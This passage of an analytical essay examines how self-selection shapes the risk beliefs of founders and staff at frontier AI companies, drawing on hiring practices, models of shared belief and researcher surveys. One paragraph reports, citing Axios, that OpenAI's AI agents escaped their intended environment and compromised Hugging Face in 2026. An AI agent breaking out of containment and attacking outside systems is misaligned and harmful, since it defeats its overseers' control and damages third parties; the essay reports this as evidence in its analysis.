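A founder can be right to enter even so. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet," in a passage that the commenter kouteiheika quotes: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the front. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if one of the existing companies builds AGI first, r the risk if the newcomer does, and s the newcomer's chance of being first. Let x be the risk that the extra competition adds whoever wins, after subtracting any benefit from safety research that the newcomer shares. Entry makes the world safer if

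s(R − r) > x

In the table, the existing companies carry a 30 percent risk and the newcomer has a one in five chance of being first.

| Newcomer's true risk | Overall risk if competition adds nothing | Added risk that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 4 points |
| 20% | 28% | 2 points |
| 30% | 30% | None |

A newcomer who claims 10 percent but is really at 20 percent delivers half the promised benefit, and a fairly small increase in competition cancels that half.

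The benefit also shrinks if the newcomer is unlikely to win. With a one in fifty chance of being first, even the safest newcomer in the table would lower the risk by only 0.4 points. A careful company that wants to lower the risk this way must therefore stay near the front, and its effort to stay there adds to the race. In July 2017 Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed to be in the business of building "safe AGI": the best AI results each year, many more chips, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. None of the four was about safety, perhaps because he was writing about resources.

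Anthropic's case relies less on winning, because it hopes to discover safety methods that others can use and, if AI turns out to be too dangerous, to produce convincing evidence of that. Andy Matuschak, a software designer, finds this unpersuasive. In notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, he objects that the company doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to its research. He also thinks it ignores the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to speed up.

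The defence depends most on the claim that AGI is "coming regardless." Suppose there is a one in five chance that nobody would build AGI without the newcomer. The risk without them is then 24 percent rather than 30, and even the safest newcomer in the table raises it to 26 by making AGI certain. This problem was more serious for DeepMind in 2010 than for Safe Superintelligence in 2024, partly because the companies founded in between had made AGI more likely. Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer of his book is not convinced, since Altman and Musk seem to have started one for reasons unrelated to China.

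Evidence about how rivals respond would help settle whether careful builders reduce the danger. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, a sacrifice for a new company. But according to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT later that year because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release its own product. Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." If the review's account is accurate, Anthropic helped speed up the race merely by having a product it could release.

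The defence would be stronger if rivals adopted safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, or if a company repeatedly gave up revenue or its lead when its own tests looked bad, and weaker if companies dropped their promises once keeping them hurt their business. OpenAI's record so far is mixed. It began as a nonprofit with no duty to make money, then decided it needed billions of dollars for computing and created a for-profit arm in 2019. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier work in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the company Hugging Face. The same article cites New York legislator Alex Bores as saying that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

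There is also some doubt about how large the difference between R and r can be. Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Careful staff and good intentions could still make one company safer than another, but if no company knows how to control a superintelligence, the safest may not be much safer than the rest.

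### Leaders who see no danger, or don't mind it

Some powerful people in AI do fit the simple argument. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up." He may have been calm partly because he had low expectations for AI. Facebook had offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned the offer down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

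Page seems to have had very high expectations of AI. According to accounts of his quarrel with Musk, he predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win, and he thought people should pursue that future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has similarly asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In the founder's model, this attitude lowers L, the loss from a catastrophe, so the founder will go ahead at a higher probability of catastrophe. Better evidence that AI will replace humanity would not give Page a reason to stop, though it might change Zuckerberg's mind.

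Yudkowsky and Soares think few people in AI accept human extinction in this way. They more often meet leaders who would regret extinction but talk about it without any sign of horror, and they cite Altman's remark about great companies as an example. They suspect calling AI a threat to the world helped such people raise money from funders who believed it more sincerely. That is possible in Altman's case, since he was about to ask Musk for support. But the suspicion is hard to test, because people can joke about something that sincerely frightens them.

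A few unworried leaders can also draw worried people into the race. Musk said he backed OpenAI because of Page's attitude, and OpenAI's conduct later gave other founders a reason to start their own companies. Selection for low concern at one company can therefore lead to selection for comparative optimism at the next.

### People who were worried and didn't start a company

To learn what sets founders apart, researchers would have to compare them with people who were just as worried and had the means to start a company but chose not to. The seven people Altman thanked for reading drafts of his essays are a small sample. One of them, Amodei, later co-founded a frontier AI company, and another, Holden Karnofsky, eventually joined it. At least two of the others, Paul Buchheit and Patrick Collison, had already founded technology companies but did not start a frontier AI lab. They may have thought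 it too dangerous, or they may have been busy. Reading a draft also doesn't prove that they agreed with it.

Another possible group is the three people Altman suggested in a June 2015 email to govern the new lab with him and Musk: Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. All three could have afforded to fund a lab. OpenAI launched with only Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The published emails don't show whether the other three refused or nobody asked them.

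Tallinn is a mixed case because he never founded an AI lab but has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In the 2011 call he wanted many more research groups that cared about safety, commercial or not. People who take the danger seriously can still doubt their own ability to reduce it. Karnofsky argued in the same call that people who understand a bomb too poorly to help defuse it should put their energy elsewhere.

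Most founders may lack that doubt. A commenter on the OpenAI emails suggests that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. If so, they would rarely try to improve someone else's project before starting their own. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind fits this, since he wanted to own it. Amodei and Sutskever fit less well, because both spent years at OpenAI first.

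Interviewers could test the idea by asking people who declined how likely a catastrophe would be if they built AGI themselves, and how likely if Google did. If they gave the same answer to both questions, while equally worried founders thought a catastrophe much less likely if they built AGI themselves, comparative optimism would separate the two groups. If those who declined also thought they would be safer than Google, the difference would more likely be their risk tolerance or an unwillingness to take part in something they consider wrong.

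## How hiring and career choice filter beliefs

Founders choose themselves, but other people also help decide who becomes an employee. A future employee chooses a field, applies for a job, passes the interviews and accepts the offer. Mild preferences at each stage can add up to a strong overall preference.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people with the right skills, half are confident that a certain company can build AGI safely, and half doubt it. At every stage, the confident people are 1.5 times as likely as the doubters to go on to the next.

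| Stage | Confident | Doubtful | Share confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skills | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Apply | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Receive an offer | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| Accept | 27 | 8 | 77% |

More than three quarters of the recruits are confident, although no single stage looks like much of a filter.

### Choosing a field and a role

Candidates mostly apply the first filter themselves, since people who doubt that AGI is possible rarely train to build it. But many people enter the field late. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Some of them probably chose the field and the company in a single decision.

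Candidates who worry about AI may turn to 80,000 Hours for advice on working at a frontier AI company, which it calls "complicated." It recommends some safety jobs, especially for people who understand the risks well and resist social pressure. It advises against most other jobs, from building larger models to sales and communications, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. In 2024, it said that events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies.

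People who follow this advice can still join a lab, but mostly in jobs meant to reduce the risk. The advice therefore sorts worried people by role as well as by company. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe, and 150 of them fill all the safety jobs. Then 20 percent of the staff are worried, but only about 6 percent of the employees outside safety jobs are.

Some critics want engineers to stay away from AI labs altogether. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Even a researcher who found something important might have signed an agreement not to take it outside the company.

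If the critics' advice to boycott the labs works, the labs' staff will become less worried on average, because the engineers most likely to follow it already fear the technology. According to the post, one researcher makes little difference, which suggests that the loss would be small. That may be true of one reader, but several hundred could change the mix of people at a company. A large enough boycott would also slow the companies down, so the advice reduces the danger only if the delay matters more than the loss of worried staff.

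### Deciding to apply

Job advertisements can discourage people from applying. xAI's advertisement for an *Exceptional Software Engineer* lists a belief among its requirements: "You believe truth-seeking AI is the most important and challenging problem." Another version, under the name SpaceXSI, includes the belief among the "basic qualifications." Read literally, the requirement excludes an engineer who thinks preventing a catastrophe is more important, though many applicants presumably skip such lines.

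OpenAI's *Core values* commits the company to "safe, beneficial AGI" and treats anything that doesn't help with that as out of scope. It also calls scale "magic" and recommends more of it when in doubt. That could put off people who think rapid scaling is the source of the danger. 80,000 Hours, for example, believes that training ever larger models probably hastens AI that could transform the world more than any other work does. Semafor's *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* reported that OpenAI adopted this list in 2023, replacing one that included "Audacious" and "Thoughtful."

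Anthropic asks its staff to "hold light and shade," by which it means taking seriously both AI's unprecedented risks and its unprecedented benefits. Someone who finds talk of catastrophe silly would feel out of place, and so might someone who sees no benefit worth the risk. A filter like this removes people at both extremes, so it could make the staff's range of views much narrower without changing the average risk estimate.

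Referrals can have a similar effect without any statement of values. Google DeepMind employees can only refer people they have a direct connection with, and must be able to vouch for their work and their "alignment to our mission and values." Friends and former colleagues often think alike, so a company that relies on referrals can reproduce its existing beliefs by accident.

### What interviewers look for

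OpenAI's *Interview guide* says the company wants people "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI" and recommends that candidates read its Charter, a statement of principles. The University of Miami's *Get a job at OpenAI* (2025) says one interview evaluates candidates' belief in the mission. But Harvard's *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) tells students to expect mainly very hard coding questions and some "big-picture" ones. If worried and unworried people are equally good at coding, a coding test can reject nine out of ten applicants without changing the mix of beliefs among the rest.

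OpenAI's recruiters also look for people who are comfortable with uncertainty, a trait OpenAI (2025) recommended in its advice to applicants. In July 2025 the company's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, told an online audience that people want to work with "like-minded people" who are eager to jump "into the unknown," according to a recap by OpenAI. Both statements are about working at a fast-changing company, and people who enjoy that may or may not be willing to risk other people's lives. In the same advice, OpenAI encouraged applicants to be curious about the ethical implications of the work, and Quiñonero Candela himself joined OpenAI to work on safety.

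At xAI, interviewers seem to spend less time on values. The first call is with an engineer and "doesn't go deep on values or culture fit," according to the University of Miami's *Get a job at xAI* (2026). The later interviews that xAI lists are technical. If xAI's stated belief about truth-seeking AI filters anyone, it probably does so by influencing who applies.

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview. Mills reports that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." A candidate's account in Glassdoor's *Anthropic Interview Questions* similarly suggests that interviewers cared whether applicants could reason seriously about AI's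 risks and benefits.

Such an interview selects for concern, since it favors people who accept that stopping might be right. It may also select for confidence in Anthropic, because the question about the stock assumes that the company would recognize when to stop. Someone who thinks Anthropic should already have stopped could answer perfectly, but probably wouldn't have applied.

The question also works less well once candidates know which answer the company wants. Mills notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or practice interviews. A well-prepared candidate who cares only about money could claim they would happily see their shares become worthless, while an honest candidate who cares about safety might admit that the loss would upset them.

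Interviewers can also redirect applicants to different jobs. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles instead, which would put worried people into the work it advises them to avoid. The University of Miami describes the reverse at xAI, where an engineer referred a platform-team candidate to the safety team because it better suited the candidate's experience. Neither report shows how often this happens.

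### Accepting the offer

Meta's recruiting for a superintelligence team in 2025 tested how much money could influence researchers' choice of employer. The company reportedly offered one researcher a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputes that figure, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Fortune (2025) cites a claim that several researchers turned Meta down to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have trusted those companies more. But Fortune also points out that top researchers at the leading labs already had high salaries and all the computing power they could want, so they gave up little by refusing Meta.

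Others accepted Meta's offers. Semafor's *Meta's new hires offer a peek into its superintelligence capabilities* reported that OpenAI supplied more of Meta's new team than any other employer, and Sam Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." If the people who left cared mainly about money, their departure made OpenAI's remaining staff more committed to its mission on average, without any change in hiring. Candidates who feared a catastrophe also had less reason to choose Meta. In its 2024 guidance, 80,000 Hours noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent Google DeepMind had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, whereas Meta had not.

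Carlsmith's account of joining Anthropic shows how a very worried person can still take a job there. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might do it anyway.

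He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. Designing Claude's character suited his background in philosophy, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance. He also feels worse when he imagines the world without Anthropic, and says he is more comfortable there than he would be at some competitors.

This is the same comparative optimism that many founders have, but in an employee. A person with the same risk estimate and a lower opinion of Anthropic would have had less reason to join. Even a company that recruits only worried people will therefore tend to employ the ones who think best of it. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most employees who praise their company will be honest, but that "they are selected for their belief in the company's decisions."

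Carlsmith also considered how the job might affect his own beliefs. He plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views, but declined to promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues'. When a commenter objected to his taking shares in the company, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate money and valued the security and freedom the shares would give him. 80,000 Hours reports that the pay keeps some people at these companies longer than they think they should stay.

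Accounts from people who choose not to work in frontier AI development are harder to find, because someone who never applies has no new job or resignation to explain. Public testimony therefore comes mainly from people who joined, including some who later quit.

### Why employees come to agree with their managers

Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, explains how a company can become more uniform than the population it hires from, often without anyone intending it. As in his work on overoptimism, people reason well but start from different beliefs. The process works as follows:

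1. A manager has to leave some decisions to employees, who will do what they think is best.
2. The manager therefore prefers to hire people with similar beliefs, since they will make what the manager regards as the right decisions.
3. Employees prefer a manager who agrees with them, because they expect that company to make better decisions.
4. Once hired, they learn from the same experiences under the same manager, which brings their beliefs closer together.

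Managers may select for agreement without meaning to, because they think they are hiring for good judgment. The candidate on Glassdoor thought Anthropic was evaluating "taste and judgment" as well as coding ability. An interviewer who thinks a safety plan is sound may see poor judgment in a candidate who calls it reckless, and vice versa. This process doesn't favor optimists in particular, since a worried founder would tend to end up with worried staff.

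Van den Steen finds that shared beliefs should be strongest among the most important employees, and in companies where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions. Frontier AI companies seem to fit this description well. Shared beliefs should also be stronger in older and more successful companies. In this model, success can produce a strong culture, although people sometimes conclude that the culture produced the success. So if a leading lab's staff agree about the danger, their agreement is no sign that they are right.

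How many rounds of hiring change the mix of beliefs among staff depends on who does the choosing. Suppose a company starts with ten confident founders and grows tenfold three times, while the pool of candidates remains evenly split between confident and doubtful. At each of three stages, a candidate deals with one person from the company, who tells them about the job, interviews them or tries to persuade them to accept. Candidates are one and a half times as likely to get through a stage if that person shares their view. The table shows the share of staff who are confident.

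| Number of staff | Founders deal with all candidates | Randomly chosen staff do | Randomly chosen staff do, with a threefold preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 79% | 79% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 68% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 62% | 95% |

If the founders stay involved, even a mild preference keeps more than three quarters of the staff on their side. If they hand over hiring, the effect of the same preference fades, because the few doubters hired early help bring in more. With a threefold preference, the founders' view persists without them. In this example, the staff eventually become as evenly split as the population if the preference at each stage is less than twofold, but never do if it is more.

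### When the staff number thousands

Exponent's *OpenAI interview process* puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in early 2026 and cites a reported plan to employ about 8,000 by the end of the year. Under that plan, more than two in five employees at the end of the year would have joined during 2026.

Many people in a group that large will have come for the pay, the status or the interesting problems. Mills reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Mills also quotes the founder of an interview coaching company, who said candidates pay for help because a few thousand dollars can bring a salary $200,000 higher.

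Anthropic may have tightened its screening in response. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says it has held culture interviews since it began, but two former employees told Mills that the interviews did not originally include the question about the stock. Some applicants remember being asked it in 2025.

Recruits with no strong view on catastrophe make the average employee more like the average engineer, but they don't necessarily change what the company does. If the people who decide which models to train are typical of the first 100 staff in the example above, 79 percent of them share the founders' view, whatever the other 9,900 employees believe. Van den Steen's finding that agreement is strongest among important employees also suggests that a survey of the whole company could miss most of the selection among those who run it.

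New employees may even uphold beliefs they don't share. In *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) show why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, and find that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations. Frontier AI companies are attractive to many engineers. An engineer who privately thinks the next model is too dangerous might criticize a colleague for delaying the launch, while an engineer at another company might insist on every safety test despite thinking the danger is exaggerated. The early staff's beliefs could then continue to govern behavior after most employees no longer held them.

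Ordinary employees can also decide who leads an AI company. According to 80,000 Hours, when OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. The employees may have shared his beliefs about AI, liked him or wanted to protect the value of their shares. So people who joined for the money could have strengthened his position even if they had no opinion about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

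The same pressure could work against leaders who wanted to stop. If Anthropic's executives ever abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons, thousands of employees could lose a great deal of money, and many could take their skills to a rival. The company asks its question about the stock going to zero to try to find out in advance which of them would accept the decision.

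## What surveys show about AI researchers' views of risk

Surveys have found that AI researchers in industry and at universities are similarly concerned about catastrophe. But "industry" includes every company that employs AI researchers, and no published survey appears to compare the risk estimates of employees at frontier AI companies with those of similar people elsewhere.

### What worries researchers most

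The largest survey comes from University College London. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations and 23 percent in industry or government.

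The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analyzed responses from only about 4 percent of the people it emailed. AI Impacts uses the 4 percent rate in its *FAQ* when comparing the survey with its own.

Of the 3,718 respondents who described in their own words what worried them most about AI, about 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure was about the same in academia and industry.

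The survey could still have missed a modest difference. About 850 respondents worked outside universities, so the true share in industry could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent.

Company researchers did differ from others on one relevant question, agreeing more often that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is the survey's clearest sign of a difference by affiliation, but it reflects their view of the public's worries, not of AI itself. A researcher who fears extinction could also agree if they think people worry too much about the water that data centers use. Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent in the rest of the sample), and almost none of them named environmental damage.

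### Researchers and the public

Researchers are much more positive about AI than the public. Only 9 percent of them thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of people in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The researchers came from many countries, but those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

AI researchers and the public largely agreed about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. They disagreed far more about the benefits. Among the public, 36 percent thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers.

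Luye Bao and two colleagues found something similar when they sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The response rate among scientists was about 8 percent. The table shows O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results.

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
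| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common attitude among the scientists was that AI brings both large risks and large benefits. In the founder's model, a larger expected benefit means a higher risk tolerance. If AI research attracts a particular kind of person, these figures suggest that it attracts people who expect large benefits more than people who see little risk. But the scientists also know more about AI than the public does, and most of the risks in these surveys are far less severe than extinction.

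People who expect AI to bring benefits can still want more oversight. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic about AI than the public, yet both groups wanted more regulation.

### Probabilities of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked researchers for probabilities, which are closer to risk estimates than statements of worry are. For the 2023 survey, they contacted around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part between October 5 and 24.

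Each participant received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent for two of the versions and 10 percent for the other. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says that the median was at least 5 percent among both industry and academic researchers.

This is the most direct comparison by workplace in any of the large surveys, and there is no sign in it that industry researchers dismiss the danger. But two groups can have the same median and very different averages. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 40 answer 1 percent and 20 answer 5 percent. If the other 40 answer 10 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, both medians are 5 percent, but the averages are 5.4 and 17.4 percent. The real answers were lopsided in this way, with an average of 16.2 percent for the general version of the question,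 more than three times the median.

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is consistent with the 3 percent in the London survey, where participants were asked only for their biggest worry.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Fortune (2026) reports that in the 2022 round of the same survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so the result doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers.

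The choice of whom to survey affects the results even more. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a close variant of the general question, and its median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Comparing frontier employees from one survey with academics from another would therefore mostly measure differences in how the organizers recruited and questioned them.

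### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who distrust the 2023 results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions, thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer," and declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. If many people who find the subject silly refuse to answer, the published estimates will be too high.

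AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it paid participants, and that 95 percent of those who answered any questions reached the end. It also separately examined respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5 percent.

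This defends the overall median well, but the comparison between workplaces is less secure because people in different jobs may have different reasons for not answering. A $50 payment probably appeals more to a doctoral student than to a highly paid engineer. An employee may also hesitate to give outsiders an opinion about their employer's technology, even anonymously. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspects that such surveys attract more junior people.

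Both large surveys also recruited participants through published papers, so an engineer who trains frontier models but never publishes could not have been invited. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising to publish the results.

### Differences by job

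Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about 10 percent replied. The table shows average agreement with five of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
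| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first three measures, industry respondents were less concerned than academics. But they were slightly more doubtful that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and they had a higher opinion of safety work than any other group, including safety researchers. None of the differences between industry and academia was large.

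The gaps between the two groups are also very uncertain, because the percentages Field reports imply only about 14 people from industry and 57 from universities. The true gap on the first statement could be as large as one point, or industry could be the more concerned group.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much wider. Differences in knowledge may explain part of it. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks (correlation −0.23). By this measure, many of the academics and industry staff were not the "equally informed" outsiders that the selection argument requires. But people who were already worried may have sought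 out the idea. Field also had respondents read a short article, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technology, and their views hardly changed.

Safety specialists also give higher probabilities. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The median includes only those who agreed to share their answers, and most people who attend such a meeting have already decided that the danger is serious.

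In an older, smaller survey from May 2021, 44 of about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. Respondents at OpenAI, a frontier company, gave an average of 21 percent, while those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is not one, gave an average of 80 percent.

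The surveys of nuclear and nanotechnology experts suggested that safety researchers at AI companies would be less worried than those elsewhere, and these averages are consistent with that. But most of the difference comes from the institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Without its staff and the people who named no employer, the average is 28 percent and the median is 26 percent, the same as the median at OpenAI. Only 27 people named an employer, and none named DeepMind. The survey is also more than five years old, and OpenAI has changed a great deal since then.

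### Inside the frontier companies

The best recent comparison that includes frontier employees is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The interviews were about AI that can do AI research, which might improve itself faster than people could follow.

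Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those who had little concern about it were academics. The frontier researchers all said that they and their colleagues discussed such scenarios regularly and that their managers encouraged it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

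In these interviews, the people building frontier AI sounded more worried than academics did, and participants offered several reasons. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the labs, a selection effect that fits the idea that people must take AGI seriously before they will work on it. One former employee thought that insiders had learned on the job, by watching earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Skeptics pointed out that labs have investors to impress and so gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, which means that some of what insiders say may be salesmanship.

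Seven people are too few to represent thousands. Field and colleagues also recruited ten of the 25 participants through referrals and through contacts made in a training program for AI safety researchers, so the frontier employees who agreed to talk may have been unusually concerned. Many of the academics were calm because they doubted that AI could automate research soon, so their calm doesn't show how they think such automation would turn out.

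Other evidence from inside the companies shows that many employees are worried, but it doesn't show what share. Fortune reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed the July 2026 letter. If these labs had 15,000 employees working on AI, the signers would be about 9 percent of them. Some employees who agreed with the letter may have been afraid to sign it, and those who signed may have had different estimates of the risk.

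*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, MacKenzie's certainty trough may apply to these companies. However, the sources may overrepresent worried employees, who have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

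The AI Whistleblower Initiative is trying to reach employees at frontier AI companies more systematically. Its anonymous survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The initiative has promised a report but has apparently not published one yet.

The report may not settle much about selection when it comes out. The survey covers which concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies respond. AIWI doesn't list the probability of catastrophe among the survey's topics. Respondents can leave out the name of their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. People with something to report also have the most reason to take part.

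### Almost no data on risk tolerance

Hardly any surveys have asked AI researchers what level of risk they would accept. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one that came close, a survey of 475 AAAI members. Seventy-seven percent prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Respondents did not have to specify what balance was acceptable, so the majority could have included both people whose limit was a 1 percent risk of extinction and people whose limit was 20 percent.

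In a survey, Field asked when people should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon," and industry respondents were more divided. But these answers don't show how much of the difference comes from risk estimates and how much from risk tolerance.

Indirect evidence suggests that low risk estimates matter more than high risk tolerance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which has interviewed many prominent people in AI. The study paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from predictions and from beliefs about cause and effect.

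Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. If builders and critics disagree in the same way, builders are willing to go ahead mostly because they think the danger is small.

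But Koçak and colleagues studied public arguments, which may differ from private reasons. They also found that guests left about 42 percent of their value judgments unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their claims about current facts. As noted earlier, builders with a high risk tolerance have a motive not to admit it.

### How large a difference could exist

The existing surveys could fail to show even a very large difference between frontier employees and other researchers. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question. If a quarter of them worked in industry, and one in ten of those worked for a frontier company, the sample would contain only about 33 frontier employees.

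If all 33 had answered zero while everyone else averaged 16 percent, the industry average would have been only 1.6 percentage points lower than the academic one. A survey of this size could reliably detect a gap between industry and academia only if it was about 3.5 points or more. It could therefore have missed a frontier workforce that saw no risk, or one whose average estimate was twice as high as everyone else's.

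The letter and the interviews make the first of those possibilities very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller gap in either direction, such as a frontier average of 10 or 22 percent.

Recording who worked at a frontier company would have allowed a direct comparison with the rest of the sample, but with 33 frontier employees, that comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 140 frontier employees, and they would have to be typical of their colleagues.

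These surveys can't show how much frontier employees differ from other researchers in risk tolerance. Even if frontier employees accepted ten times as much risk on average, the probabilities in these surveys would be the same as long as both groups estimated the danger to be the same.

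## Whether safety-motivated entrants weaken the effect

Some people start or join AI companies mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They could weaken the effect of self-selection by raising the average risk estimate inside a company, changing the company's decisions, or changing what the whole industry does. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a company could hire enough worried people that its staff are no more optimistic on average than the rest of the field, and still train the same models it would have trained without those hires.

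### Twenty worried people among 125

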